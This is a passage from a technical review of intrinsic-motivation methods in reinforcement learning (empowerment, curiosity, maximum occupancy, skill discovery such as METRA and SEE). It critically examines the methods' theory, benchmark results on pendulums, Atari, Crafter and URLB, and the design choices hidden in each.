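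Longer tasks and altered dynamics require more steps in the proof, and the bound may be well below what the agent would achieve. Eysenbach and Levine present their method as a simple one with a guarantee, not as the best available for robustness. The guarantee covers only the disturbances in the adversary's set, and a random action can be the wrong response to other disturbances. For example, a robot on a narrow bridge is safer without random steps.

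The theorem supports adding an intrinsic term to a task reward, but it gives little support for using the intrinsic term alone, as the maximum occupancy principle does. If the task reward is zero, the theorem only limits how far an adversary can lower the reward below zero. It doesn't establish whether the agent would stay upright or reach a destination.

### How much of a controller depends on its goal

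Shah and Tiomkin (2026), in *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production*, make a stronger claim about disturbances. They argue that an optimal controller contains a part that resists disturbances whatever the goal, and they derive an intrinsic reward from it. They assume known, smooth dynamics that are approximately linear near a planned trajectory, and costs that are approximately quadratic. The optimal action is then

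*u* = *ū* + *d* + *K* δ*x*

where *ū* is the planned action, *d* is a correction that moves the system towards its goal, and δ*x* is how far a disturbance has pushed the state off the trajectory. Shah and Tiomkin call *d* extrinsic and the feedback term *K* δ*x* intrinsic.

The proof uses the fact that when the designer penalises the squared distance from a goal *g*, the slope of the penalty at any point depends on *g*, but its curvature is the same everywhere. The correction *d* depends on the slope of the expected future cost, and the gain *K* depends on its curvature *V*, so moving the goal changes *d* but not *K*.

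But the designer chooses the curvature as well. The formula for the gain is

*K* = −(*c*_uu + *f*_uᵀ*V* *f*_u)⁻¹ *f*_uᵀ*V* *f*_x

where *f*_x and *f*_u measure how the next state responds to the current state and action, and *c*_uu is the curvature of the penalty on effort. The curvature of the penalty on errors, *c*_xx, enters through the equation for *V*. Both are weights in a task cost, like the coefficients in the Farama pendulum formula.

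Consider a system in which deviations double at every step unless the controller acts, so that *x*′ = 2*x* + *u*, and let the cost be *q*(*x* − *g*)² + *u*². Solving the equations for an unlimited horizon gives the following results:

| Weight on errors, *q* | Size of the gain | What remains of a deviation of 1 after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.62 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.02 |

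The dynamics here require a gain of at least 1.5 from any controller that penalizes errors at all. If deviations halve by themselves, that requirement disappears. The gain is then almost zero when *q* is close to zero and 0.27 when *q* is 1, so how strongly the controller resists a push is largely up to the designer.

The goal can also affect the gain indirectly. In a pendulum, *f*_x depends on where the rod is, and the goal determines where the controller takes it. A controller that holds the rod at the top faces growing deviations, while one that holds it at the bottom does not, so their gains differ even with identical weights. Shah and Tiomkin's split is useful algebra, but it separates the location of the goal from the response to disturbances only for a given trajectory and set of weights.

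Their intrinsic reward is better protected from the designer's choices than the gain is. They call it controllable information production and define it as the rate at which small deviations would grow if the agent continued with its planned actions and did not react to them. In the example with doubling deviations, the accumulated error cost over *T* steps is

*Y* = *q*(1 + 2² + 2⁴ + … + 2²ᵀ)

and ln *Y*/(2*T*) approaches ln 2, or 0.69 nats per step, as *T* grows. The weight contributes only ln *q*/(2*T*). With *q* = 100, this is 0.23 over 10 steps and less than 0.005 over 500. Shah and Tiomkin prove the general version for any bounded, positive weights.

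However, this rate's appearance in the mathematics of optimal control does not show that an agent should maximise it. An optimal controller designed to hold a rod at the bottom keeps it there, where deviations hardly grow. The rate also has no term for the effect of the motor. If the motor in the doubling example stopped working, deviations would still grow at 0.69 nats per step, although the agent could no longer control them. Experiments are needed to show whether seeking states where deviations grow quickly produces useful behaviour, and Shah and Tiomkin also ran some.

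*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent's empowerment can be in tension with its plasticity, defined as how much its observations can influence its actions. The paper also shows that an agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment over the agent. The tension arises because the information shared between actions and observations is the sum of what flows in each direction, and the total is limited. If an agent has one switch and sees one lamp, the total is at most 1 bit per step. When the agent flips the switch at random and the lamp always follows, all of that information flows from agent to lamp, so the agent's choices cannot also depend on what the lamp did before. An agent needs that dependence to reject a disturbance, because it has to observe the disturbance before correcting for it.

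## Simulations in which agents have no task reward

An intrinsic objective can have attractive mathematical properties and still produce useless behaviour. Researchers have therefore tested simulated agents whose only reward was intrinsic, using pendulums, video games and walking robots. The agents' behaviour often looks purposeful, but how much of this comes from the objective depends on what else the experimenters supplied, such as the equations of motion, a list of things worth controlling or a definition of death.

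### Balancing by empowerment

Tiomkin and colleagues' empowerment controller, which swung up a single pendulum, also controlled two harder systems. One was a double pendulum, two rods joined end to end, with a weak motor only at the joint between them. The motor cannot push the system in every direction, and a double pendulum can move chaotically. The controller still got both rods upright from a hanging start by moving to a more empowered state at each step. The other system was a 10-kilogram cart carrying a 1-kilogram pole on a hinge. The controller balanced the pole, which it could move only by driving the cart with a motor.

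These results are modest evidence that the behaviour is generic. The same objective worked on three machines, but all three are upside-down pendulums, and in each the most sensitive state is the one an engineer would choose as the goal. Tiomkin and colleagues write that their method takes an agent only to very specific points, and that the greedy version, which looks only for the best next step, is unlikely to control anything as complex as a humanoid robot. They propose combining empowerment with problem-specific goals and a learned model of the dynamics, which amounts to the weak thesis.

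### Seeking out instability

Shah and Tiomkin later did get a simulated humanoid upright without a task reward, using controllable information production instead of empowerment. Controllable information production is the sum of a system's positive Lyapunov exponents, calculated open-loop. These exponents measure how fast small deviations in the system's state grow, and there is one for each independent direction in which the state can deviate. If a deviation grows in proportion to e^(λ*t*), its exponent is λ, so deviations with a negative exponent die out.

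For a frictionless pendulum one metre long, balanced at the top, the two exponents are +3.13 and −3.13 per second. The sum of the positive exponents is 3.13 nats, or about 4.5 bits, per second. A deviation in the growing direction becomes about 23 times as large every second. At the bottom, small swings neither grow nor shrink, so both exponents are zero and so is the sum. "Information" refers to differences that start out too small to measure and become visible as they grow. The sum excludes negative exponents because shrinking deviations provide no new information.

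To act on this objective, the agent simulates hundreds or thousands of action sequences. It scores each one by the growth rate along the resulting path and, in some tasks, subtracts a penalty for effort. It then improves the best sequences, carries out the first action of the highest-scoring one, and plans again.

Shah and Tiomkin tested four systems, all starting from a hanging position: a pole on a cart, a double pendulum with a motor at its base, a triple pendulum with a motor at every joint, and the "gibbon", a flat humanoid attached by its feet to fixed points. They recorded the height of the tip, or of the gibbon's head, over the last tenth of each run, on a scale from 0 (hanging) to 1 (fully upright).

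| System | Controllable information production | Empowerment | State entropy, same planner | Best of four methods that learn from interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Double pendulum | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Triple pendulum | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Gibbon | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.51 |

Scores near 0.5 are less impressive than they sound, because a single rod that whirls round at a steady speed also averages 0.5.

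The methods in these columns were not tested under equal conditions. The new method plans with the exact dynamics, while the learning methods used their default settings and had to learn from experience what the motors do. The empowerment controller had the dynamics but not the planner, and chose each action greedily. It failed on the double pendulum but had earlier succeeded on one with the motor at the middle joint, so part of the gap between 0.99 and 0.54 may come from the planner or the position of the motor. The fairest comparison is with state entropy, a reward for passing through varied states, because that method used the same planner. It never got above 0.55, so the planner alone does not explain the result.

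Shah and Tiomkin acknowledge that the rival objectives were not designed to produce useful physical skills such as getting upright. A skill-discovery agent that learns several distinguishable ways to swing has met its objective, even if none of them ends at the top. The comparison lacks a task-optimised agent. Running the same planner with a reward for height would show whether the intrinsic objective is any better than rewarding the result directly.

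They also adjusted the settings for each system. The planner looked 128 steps ahead for the triple pendulum and 512 for the gibbon. The weight on effort was 0 for two systems, 2.5 for the triple pendulum and 9 for the gibbon. Choosing that weight involves the same kind of judgement as choosing the effort term in the Farama pendulum formula.

The fifth environment had no unstable position to find, which made it a useful check on how general the objective is. The agent steered a ball inside a box whose walls halved the ball's speed at each impact. It kept the ball away from the walls, because hitting one damps the growth of deviations, and the ball covered less of the box than one pushed at random. None of the five environments contained an instability that the agent could not control, which is where an objective with no term for the motor's effect ought to go wrong.

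### Curiosity in video games

In an early large-scale test of agents with no task reward, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The only reward was curiosity, measured as prediction error. The researchers used the game scores only afterwards, to see how well the agents had played.

In 75% of the Atari games, the better version of the agent scored higher than random play. If curiosity were unrelated to score, one would expect about half. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, each broken brick makes the remaining pattern more complicated and harder to predict, so a curious agent keeps breaking them. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once found 11 levels and some secret rooms, and defeated bosses.

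Beating random play is a weak test, though, and in some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works in games because designers guide players from one new thing to the next. This explanation is plausible, and it means the success depends partly on how games are designed, since the most useful states in a warehouse or a hospital ward are not reached through the most surprising ones.

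Even in games, pursuing an intrinsic reward can lead to different behavior from pursuing the task reward. When Burda and colleagues had curiosity-driven agents control both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator. Sustaining such rallies takes considerable skill, but a player has to end rallies to win.

The study also dealt with a subtle way for a task to enter the experiment. In most training setups, the agent receives a signal when an episode ends, and in many games an episode ends when the player dies. An agent that receives a reward of 1 for every step it survives can score highly in Breakout without knowing anything else about the game. Burda and colleagues therefore removed the signal, so death only returned the agent to the start. The agents still avoided dying, because they had seen the start many times and could predict it well.

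This caution depends on death returning the agent to a familiar starting point. If each death led to a new, randomly generated level, the same reward could encourage the agent to die.

### Variety as the only aim

Death plays a much larger role in the simulations by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues. Their maximum-occupancy agents get reward for varied actions, which a dead agent can no longer take. In one simulation, an agent lived in a grid of four rooms, each with food in a corner, and lost a unit of energy at every step. When well fed, it roamed through all four rooms, and when nearly out of energy, it went straight to the food. An agent rewarded for eating mostly stayed close to one food source, and an agent that moved at random starved before seeing much of the grid.

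In another grid, a cat chased a mouse that had to get past it to eat. The maximum-occupancy mouse learned to lure the cat around an obstacle, then dash for the food, and it went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. A mouse rewarded only for staying alive also learned to do this, but went clockwise up to 90% of the time. When the task was to keep a pole from falling off balance on a cart, the survival-rewarded agent held the pole nearly upright, while the maximum-occupancy agent swung it from side to side over most of the permitted range, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe as dancing. A four-legged maximum-occupancy robot learned to walk, jump and spin, and when the researchers added energy and a food source, it walked directly to the food before wandering off again.

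The reward-trained agents also took some random actions, at a rate that made them live about as long on average as the maximum-occupancy agents, so the extra variety in the maximum-occupancy agents' behaviour did not come from recklessness. But occasional random actions are a crude way to add variety. An agent that maximised survival plus the entropy of its actions would be a stronger comparison, and it would probably dance as well. The simulations show that an agent can behave in varied ways and still be competent at staying alive, but not that the variety is useful, since the agents' objective is to maximise it.

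Empowerment-seeking agents behaved differently in the same worlds. In the four rooms, the agent went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. With the cart, it held the pole upright, much as the survival-rewarded agent did. "Intrinsic motivation" therefore covers objectives that produce different behaviour, and the success of one is weak evidence that another will work.

Maximum occupancy also does not reliably lead an agent to seek information. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) sets up a choice between an informative action, which reveals an unknown fact about the world, and a noisy action, which leads at random to one of two states. Nothing more can happen after either action. With equal weights on both entropies, the informative action earns zero for its outcome, because that outcome is not random, while the noisy action earns log 2. The exponentials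 of these rewards are 1 and 2, and the best policy chooses actions in proportion to them, so it picks the informative action one third of the time and the noisy action two thirds of the time.

### Collecting and building in an open world

Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional relative of Minecraft, offers far more to do than a pendulum simulation. The player gathers wood and stone, makes tools, eats, sleeps and fights off monsters. According to *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the game's 22 achievements depend on one another in a hierarchy up to eight levels deep, with collecting a diamond at the deepest level.

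Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, trained an agent to seek empowerment in a fast version of this game. Their method, SEE ("Skills Estimate Empowerment"), relies on two quantities. The potential empowerment of a state is the most information that any set of skills could carry from that state into the future. Effective empowerment is the amount that the agent's present skills carry, so it is a lower bound on potential empowerment.

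Suppose an agent stands beside a crafting table with some wood and has four skills, each of which reliably leaves it with a different set of possessions. Its effective empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In an empty field with nothing to collect, all four skills leave it with the same possessions, so its effective empowerment is 0 bits. An agent that can estimate its effective empowerment has a reason to walk to the table.

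SEE trains one policy to seek empowered states and a second to execute skills. Each round of training in Crafter goes roughly as follows:

1. The first policy acts for 100 steps and hands over control wherever it has arrived.
2. The program draws a random code, and the second policy acts on that code for up to 900 steps.
3. A classifier learns to infer the code from the state at the handover and a later state. The second policy earns reward when its behaviour makes the code easy to infer, much as in DIAYN.
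4. The program estimates how well the skills would do from any given state, averaged over eight random codes. This estimate is the first policy's reward.

In earlier learned versions of empowerment, one policy had to act unpredictably to measure its influence. Dividing the work between two policies solves this problem, because the second measures influence while the first can go directly to a good position. The skills are also closed-loop, because the second policy responds to its observations.

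The agent reached 7 to 8 of the 22 achievements per episode. The best earlier result for an intrinsic reward was about 5.5. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) achieved it by rewarding an agent for reaching states from which the future was hard to predict. In one episode of SEE, the first policy collected wood, built a table and made a sword. Different skills then led to making a pickaxe, planting a sapling, building a furnace or defeating an enemy. Ji and colleagues also trained an agent on a reward of 1 for every step it survived. It learned to stay alive but did not learn complex crafting, so survival alone does not explain what the empowered agent learned.

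SEE's lead over the earlier method is real but hard to interpret, because for every step counted towards its training budget, the program ran another 0.9 uncounted steps from exact copies of states the agent had reached. Including these, SEE had nearly twice as much simulated experience. Few real environments allow anyone to copy a state and try again from it.

It is also unclear whether empowerment produced the achievements. The skill reward is a lower bound on empowerment only if it includes a normalising term. Because this term discourages exploration, Ji and colleagues left it out at first and phased it in between 30% and 80% of the way through training. The agent got its highest score, more than 9 achievements, when they left the term out for the whole of training. Keeping the term in throughout is most faithful to the theory, but it gave the worst result, with far fewer achievements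 learned.

Most strikingly, agents early in training surrounded themselves with plants and crafting tables at night, when enemies appear. Ji and colleagues found such structures in all five training runs. Empowerment is not the only objective that leads to such building. *CrafterDojo* (2025) describes an expert agent trained on task rewards that also built shelters so that it could sleep safely, and placed stones to block arrows. No achievement is awarded for building a shelter, and both kinds of agent seem to have found building useful as protection from monsters.

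### What the designer still chooses

Crafter gives the agent 1,345 numbers at each step. Ji and colleagues computed empowerment over only the 12 that describe the agent's inventory. They left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent seeking control over those numbers might learn skills for making itself ill.

Their reason for this choice is sensible, but the 12 numbers closely match what the test measures. They count six materials and six tools, and Crafter has an achievement for obtaining each one. Four more achievements involve placing something from the inventory. An agent that seeks many different inventories will therefore collect achievements, whatever else it does. Ji and colleagues varied the classifier, the handover and the normalising term, but not this choice, so it is unclear how much of the score depends on it.

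In a second environment, the choice of which variables to include in empowerment also changed what the agent learned to do. A four-legged "ant" shared an arena with a ball. When Ji and colleagues defined empowerment over all 42 numbers describing the ant and the ball, the ant walked to the middle of the arena, where it had the most room to move, and its skills took it in different directions from there. When they defined it over the ball's position alone, the ant went to the ball, and its skills kicked and dribbled it in different directions. The body, physics and algorithm were the same in both versions, but they had placed the ball at the centre in the second, so the kicking is better evidence of the effect than the walk to the ball.

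Mohamed and colleagues made similar choices. In one set of experiments, their agents explored the full state. In another, the researchers narrowed the reward to the position of a robot's torso or of the cube it was supposed to move. They call this narrowing "incorporating prior knowledge".

The horizon also matters. With a horizon of a twentieth of a second instead of half a second, the effect of a small kick to the one-metre pendulum differs by less than 1% between the top and the bottom, because gravity has had little time to act. The objective would then be almost the same in every position, so the controller would have little incentive to swing the pendulum up.

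Noise settings matter too, because in a continuous environment SEE, like DIAYN, can get a high reward for skills that barely differ, such as twitches of one joint. Ji and colleagues prevented this by adding random noise to the states before they reached the classifier, so that only movements larger than the noise would raise the reward. They also restricted the form of the classifier. With a more flexible one, the ant's estimated empowerment was higher but its behaviour was worse, and in the ball environment the skills hardly moved the ball.

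If a higher estimate can go with worse behaviour, as in this last result, designers can't judge an intrinsic reward by that estimate alone. Ji and colleagues tracked achievements and the distances to the ball, the blocks and the centre of the arena. These are task scores. The agent never receives them, but a researcher who uses them to choose between versions of the reward is still using task information to design it.

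The maximum-occupancy simulations depend heavily on the definition of death. For the pole on a cart, an episode ended when the pole leaned more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the edge. For the four-legged robot, it ended when the torso touched the ground or rose too high. The robot got no reward for staying on its feet, but the researchers chose to count falling over as death. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), which extends the principle to worlds the agent can only partly observe, states that its calculation must assign zero value to every state in which energy has run out.

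Zero is a natural value for death when the agent chooses from a list of actions, because the entropy of such a choice is never negative. The entropy of a continuous action can be negative. For example, a torque drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the designer expresses the same torque in units ten times as large, the range becomes −0.1 to 0.1 and the entropy becomes ln 0.2, or −1.61 nats. Each step the agent survives then adds a negative reward, so it should prefer to die at once. A change of units can therefore reverse the agent's preference for staying alive, unless the designer corrects for it.

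Resets and starting positions are easier to overlook. Ji and colleagues trained the two policies separately from the same starting state, with no handover between them. The skills were still meaningful, but the empowerment-seeking policy no longer reliably reached the centre of the arena or, in a third environment, the blocks that a robot gripper could push. The agent must practise its skills in many places before it can tell which are good.

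### Is this reward engineering under another name?

Arguably, these researchers have only moved the task from the reward into the list of variables. Under Oudeyer and Kaplan's strict test, an intrinsic measure should be computable without knowledge of what its inputs mean. Empowerment over the inventory fails this test because somebody had to know which 12 of the 1,345 numbers represented the inventory.

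Ji and colleagues argue that choosing what an agent tries to control is unavoidable and legitimate, because empowerment has always been relative to what an agent perceives. They compare the agent to an animal, which seeks control only over what it can sense, with senses that are a product of evolution. They add that the restriction does not limit the policy's inputs, so the ant can still use information about its own legs to reach the ball.

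Shah and Tiomkin take the opposite view. They consider designer-chosen variables a defect of methods based on mutual information, because these variables bias the agent towards what the designer had in mind. They instead measure a property of the dynamics that, they argue, requires no such choice. Their proof that the weights drop out shows that this is correct in the limit of a long horizon. In practice, their method still depends on design choices, including a finite horizon, a penalty on effort, and a humanoid that hangs by its feet and cannot walk away.

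The first reply is more convincing, because choosing what an agent should control gives it less information than a task reward does. Ji and colleagues specified that the ant should control the ball, but not where to kick it, and the same training produced kicks in many directions, whereas a reward for scoring a goal would have produced kicks in one. The choice therefore works like a specification for a family of tasks. A designer can make it with some confidence if they know that the robot will handle blocks, even if they don't know what people will want built.

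Choosing which variables the agent seeks to control is still engineering, and it can fail as a task reward can. An agent that seeks control over its inventory has no incentive to spare the last tree, just as the boat in the lagoon had no incentive to finish the race. Leaving health off the list stops the agent from practising ways to hurt itself, but health then matters only to the extent that injury or death limits what the agent can do with its possessions.

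The choice of variables also limits what these simulations can show about genericity. The experiment that gave the ant all 42 variables comes closest to testing it, and there the ant walked to the middle of the arena and ignored the ball. A stronger test would fix one rule for choosing the variables, the horizon and the noise before anyone had seen the environments, then apply it to all of them. The pendulum experiments come fairly close to this, but they cover a narrow range of machines. The experiments in richer environments cover more, but in those a person who knew the game first told the agent which part of it to play with.

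## Tests on new tasks and unseen environments

An agent trained without a task can learn striking behaviour that does not help it with any task. Researchers test for this by giving the agent a new task or level and comparing it with other agents, ideally including one trained on task rewards alone. In some studies, the agent explores without a task reward and then adapts to a task. Other studies add an intrinsic bonus to the task reward, or train on one set of levels and test on another.

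### A shared benchmark for pretraining

By 2021 there were many methods for pretraining an agent without a task reward, but their inventors had tested them on different tasks and with different learning algorithms. In *URLB*, Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) tested eight of them on the same benchmark, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark. It has three simulated robots, which are a two-legged walker, a quadruped and an arm. Each robot has four tasks, and the walker's are standing, walking, running and flipping.

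1. The agent controls the robot for up to 2 million steps with only an intrinsic reward.
2. It keeps its trained networks and practises one task for 100,000 steps with the task reward.
3. The experimenters divide its score by that of an expert, an agent that trained on the task reward for 2 million steps.

The expert's score only sets the scale. The more informative comparison is with an agent that starts from random networks and gets the same 100,000 steps of task reward. Both agents use the same learning algorithm, so they differ only in whether they were pretrained.

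The best pretrained agents reached 40% to 70% of the expert's score. When the robots observed their exact joint positions and speeds, agents trained from scratch did about as well as most of the pretrained ones. The agents trained from scratch did much worse when the robots observed camera images, which suggests that part of the benefit of pretraining was learning to interpret the images.

Pretraining with similar-sounding rewards could have opposite effects. With exact observations, a quadruped trained from scratch scored 229 at walking. After 2 million steps of pretraining with random network distillation, which rewards observations that look unfamiliar to a neural network, it scored 826. After the same amount of pretraining with the intrinsic curiosity module, which rewards prediction errors in features related to the agent's own actions, it scored 143.

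The skill-discovery methods did worst as a group. An arm pretrained with DIAYN scored 19 at reaching for the top right, compared with 94 for one trained from scratch. Laskin and colleagues suspect that such methods learn too few skills, since DIAYN had only 16 codes to represent everything an arm can do. They also point out that earlier tests made skill discovery look better by ending the episode when the robot fell over, which gave the agent a hint about the task. Burda and colleagues removed the same hint from their video games.

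Longer pretraining did not raise the later score in 9 of 18 comparisons. The APS method, which rewards both distinct skills and varied observations, raised the arm's top-right score to 186 after 100,000 steps of pretraining, but after 2 million steps the score was 81, lower than without pretraining. An agent can evidently become so specialised in its intrinsic objective that it has to unlearn much of what it knows.

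### Keeping the model and discarding the values

Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, attributed much of the trouble to what the agents carried over to new tasks. The benchmark's agents had a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from an action. A critic trained on curiosity estimates future curiosity, which is of little use when the reward changes to walking speed, even though the way the robot moves stays the same.

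Researchers used an agent called Dreamer, which trains inside a world model, a learned network that predicts the consequences of actions. After pretraining, they kept the world model and discarded the critic. They also kept the policy for the walker and the quadruped, whose task rewards change at almost every step. They discarded it for the arm, because a policy that had learned to roam kept missing the small target areas. Deciding whether to keep the policy therefore requires knowing in advance what kind of reward the task will use.

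With camera images and 100,000 steps on each task, Dreamer trained from scratch reached 28% of the expert's score. The pretrained version, which also had a better planner, reached 94%. Pretraining follows the same logic as the theorems on reward-free exploration.

Both percentages are relative to an expert that had no world model, which gave the pretrained agent an advantage. Rajeswar and colleagues also report the scores of a Dreamer agent that trained on each task for 2 million steps. The pretrained agent scored clearly higher than this stronger agent on three of the twelve tasks, within 2% of it on two and lower on seven. On average, its score was about 102% of Dreamer's with the walker, 91% with the quadruped and 87% with the arm. It fell furthest behind at making the quadruped run, where it scored 642 to Dreamer's 904.

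It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the intrinsic rewards. For the arm, pretraining the world model on random actions worked better than pretraining it with most kinds of curiosity. Random actions were less useful for the walker and the quadruped, which have to stay upright to discover much.

The robot in this benchmark barely changes when the task is introduced, which favours model-based methods. In a harder test, the researchers pretrained an agent on the ordinary robots and then fine-tuned it on versions with delays, sensor noise and altered bodies. It still outperformed an agent trained from scratch with the same 100,000 steps. When the changes to the quadruped were mild or moderate, the pretrained agent also beat a Dreamer agent trained on the altered robot for a million steps.

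### When pretraining pays for itself

The benchmark's headline scores leave out the 2 million pretraining steps. Laskin and colleagues justify this by assuming that interaction without reward is unlimited. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) makes a similar assumption by defining the problem so that the agent has far fewer steps for each task than for pretraining. This makes sense when rewards are harder to obtain than interaction, for example if a person has to judge every attempt. It makes less sense for a physical robot, which wears out just as fast when it explores without reward.

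*Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) makes the usual argument that pretraining is "amortized across all potential downstream tasks". The number of tasks needed before pretraining saves steps depends on how fast an agent could learn each one without it. Each robot in the benchmark has four tasks, so the pretrained agent uses 2.4 million steps in total, 2 million for pretraining and 100,000 for each task. Training Dreamer on each task for 2 million steps takes 8 million, but Dreamer may not need that many to match the pretrained agent's scores. If it needed 600,000 steps per task, the two approaches would have used the same number of steps after four tasks, and if it needed 300,000, after ten. The paper is missing a comparison with a Dreamer agent that gets the same 2.4 million steps, spread over all four tasks, and uses one world model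 for all of them.

### Skills that cover distance

DIAYN can settle for skills that barely differ. METRA, short for "metric-aware abstraction", fixes this by paying for distance as well. In Park, Rybkin and Levine's *METRA* (2023), the distance between two states is the smallest number of steps it takes to get from one to the other. A network φ places every state on a map with few dimensions, under the constraint that a single step can move the agent at most one unit. Each skill is a direction *z* on this map, and the reward for a step is

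*r* = (φ(*s*′) − φ(*s*)) · *z*

Over an episode these rewards telescope, as in potential-based shaping, so their sum is just the distance travelled in the chosen direction. A robot that waves an arm and returns to its starting pose earns nothing, while one that runs in a consistent direction for 200 steps can earn up to 200. Because the map has so few dimensions, it mainly represents whatever takes longest to change. A walking robot can move its legs quickly but needs a long time to cross a field, so it learns to travel in many directions and does not learn most leg poses.

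The agent can also use the map to pursue a goal without further training. It locates its current state and the goal on the map, then uses the skill that points from that state to the goal.

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in simulation, using four robots and a kitchen environment. Only METRA learned to move a quadruped and a humanoid around using camera images. The researchers coloured the floor so that the images would show the robot's position, but they did not end episodes when it fell. They then froze the skills and trained a controller to choose among them for a task reward. METRA's skills gave the best or nearly the best results across five tasks.

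That test compared METRA only with other skill-discovery methods. The result shows that METRA is a better way to learn skills than those methods, but not that a designer with a task in mind should learn skills first. The tasks also suit METRA, since reaching distant points and jumping hurdles both reward an agent that has learned to cover ground. Skills chosen for distance might be less useful where the important action is quick, such as pressing a stop button.

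### Is it still mutual information?

Park and colleagues presented METRA as a break with mutual information. Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, dispute this. They show that the way METRA trains its map is approximately a way of maximising a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and the changes they produce. The bound has two parts:

- a positive part, which grows when the agent moves in the direction of its own skill
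- a negative part, which penalises movement that would match randomly drawn skills just as well.

METRA uses something close to both parts to draw the map, but rewards the policy only for the positive part.

This analysis led to a simpler method, contrastive successor features (CSF), which trains the map directly on the mutual-information bound and uses METRA's reward for the policy. The successor features predict how far the agent will eventually move along each dimension of the map, which makes it easy to calculate the value of any direction. Across six environments, with ten runs in each, CSF performed about as well as METRA, though METRA was slightly better at reaching goals with the humanoid.

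METRA's unusual distance measure is not essential, as Zheng and colleagues argue. But when they put the negative part back into the policy's reward, so that it estimated mutual information properly, CSF failed to discover skills. The SEE agent in Crafter also did best without its normalising term. The most successful skill learners therefore do not quite maximise mutual information, so the theorem that supports starting from skills that do so does not directly apply to them. CSF is also fragile, since plausible alternatives to its formula for scoring a match between a skill and a movement ruined its performance.

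### Newer results and added guidance

METRA remains a standard baseline, and some newer methods outperform it by using more information about what people want. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) tested METRA on a humanoid with 69 degrees of freedom, many more than most test robots have, and found that the skills it learned were not meaningful. A body this complex can move in a great many ways, few of which people would find useful. The paper therefore organises the space of skills around recorded reference motions before exploration begins. The resulting skills did better on later tasks than those from pure skill discovery or from imitation alone.

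Meta Motivo, a humanoid controller that Andrea Tirinzoni and colleagues at Meta released in 2024, also relies on recorded motion. During pretraining it learns a large family of behaviours, each with its own code, and a training signal keeps them close to a library of human motion capture. A user can then give it a reward function, a target pose or a movement to follow, and it selects a suitable code and acts without further training. In its developers' tests, it was competitive with agents trained separately for each task. That is a strong result for reuse, but the human recordings supply much of the guidance that a task reward would otherwise provide, by steering the agent towards movements such as walking upright and away from flailing on the floor.

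*Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) uses a large model, pretrained on other data, to steer the agent towards desirable skills. A controller that chose one of these skills every 50 steps learned to reach goals faster than one that used METRA's skills.

When the task can influence learning, the results improve again. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) reports success rates on a simulated task in which a robot arm pushes a coffee mug. An agent that relied on curiosity succeeded 30% of the time, one with DIAYN's skills 62%, and one with METRA's 76%. The paper's own method, which uses METRA only to supply an initial library of skills, reached 89%. Wayfarer, the Atari agent in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), has no separate pretraining phase. It discovers skills while playing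 for points, so its choices in the game determine which skills it gets the chance to learn.

### Curiosity against a hand-made curriculum

Some comparisons include engineered rewards. In *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) at Google DeepMind rewarded a simulated robot arm only for prediction errors. Over 100,000 episodes, it learned to push cubes up the sloping walls of its workspace, lift them, balance them on their edges and eventually pick up two at a time. A small humanoid learned to balance on one foot and to catch itself after leaping backwards.

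None of these behaviours lasted. Once the arm could predict what happened when it lifted a cube, lifting no longer earned a reward, and training replaced the skill with a new behaviour. The researchers therefore saved copies of the policy during training. They then gave an agent the task of lifting the red cube and let it use five saved behaviours chosen at random.

The agent with the saved behaviours learned about as fast as a comparison agent whose curriculum people had designed for this task, with separate rewards for reaching the cube and moving it. Behaviours saved midway through the exploration phase helped more than those saved early or late, which fits the benchmark's finding that more pretraining is not always better.

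Curiosity can therefore replace a hand-written curriculum for the steps leading up to a task. But this experiment covered only one task and one arm, in a workspace that contained little besides the cubes, so almost any surprising event was likely to involve them. The agent also still needed a reward for lifting. The comparison counted interaction only from the start of the lifting task, which leaves out the exploration that produced the saved behaviours. Someone who only wanted the red cube lifted would have needed less interaction with a hand-written curriculum.

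### Adding a bonus to the task reward

Instead of using a separate pretraining phase, a designer can train an agent on the task reward plus an intrinsic bonus multiplied by a chosen weight, β. This agent is fairly simple to compare with one trained with β set to zero, because both use the same number of steps.

Novelty bonuses became popular largely through one Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb down ladders, cross a room and jump over a skull to reach a key before scoring anything. Random play almost never gets that far, and bonuses raised scores enormously. Adrien Ali Taïga and colleagues tested whether the gains extended to the rest of the Atari collection. They combined several bonus methods with the same underlying algorithm and compared them with ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally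 a random one.

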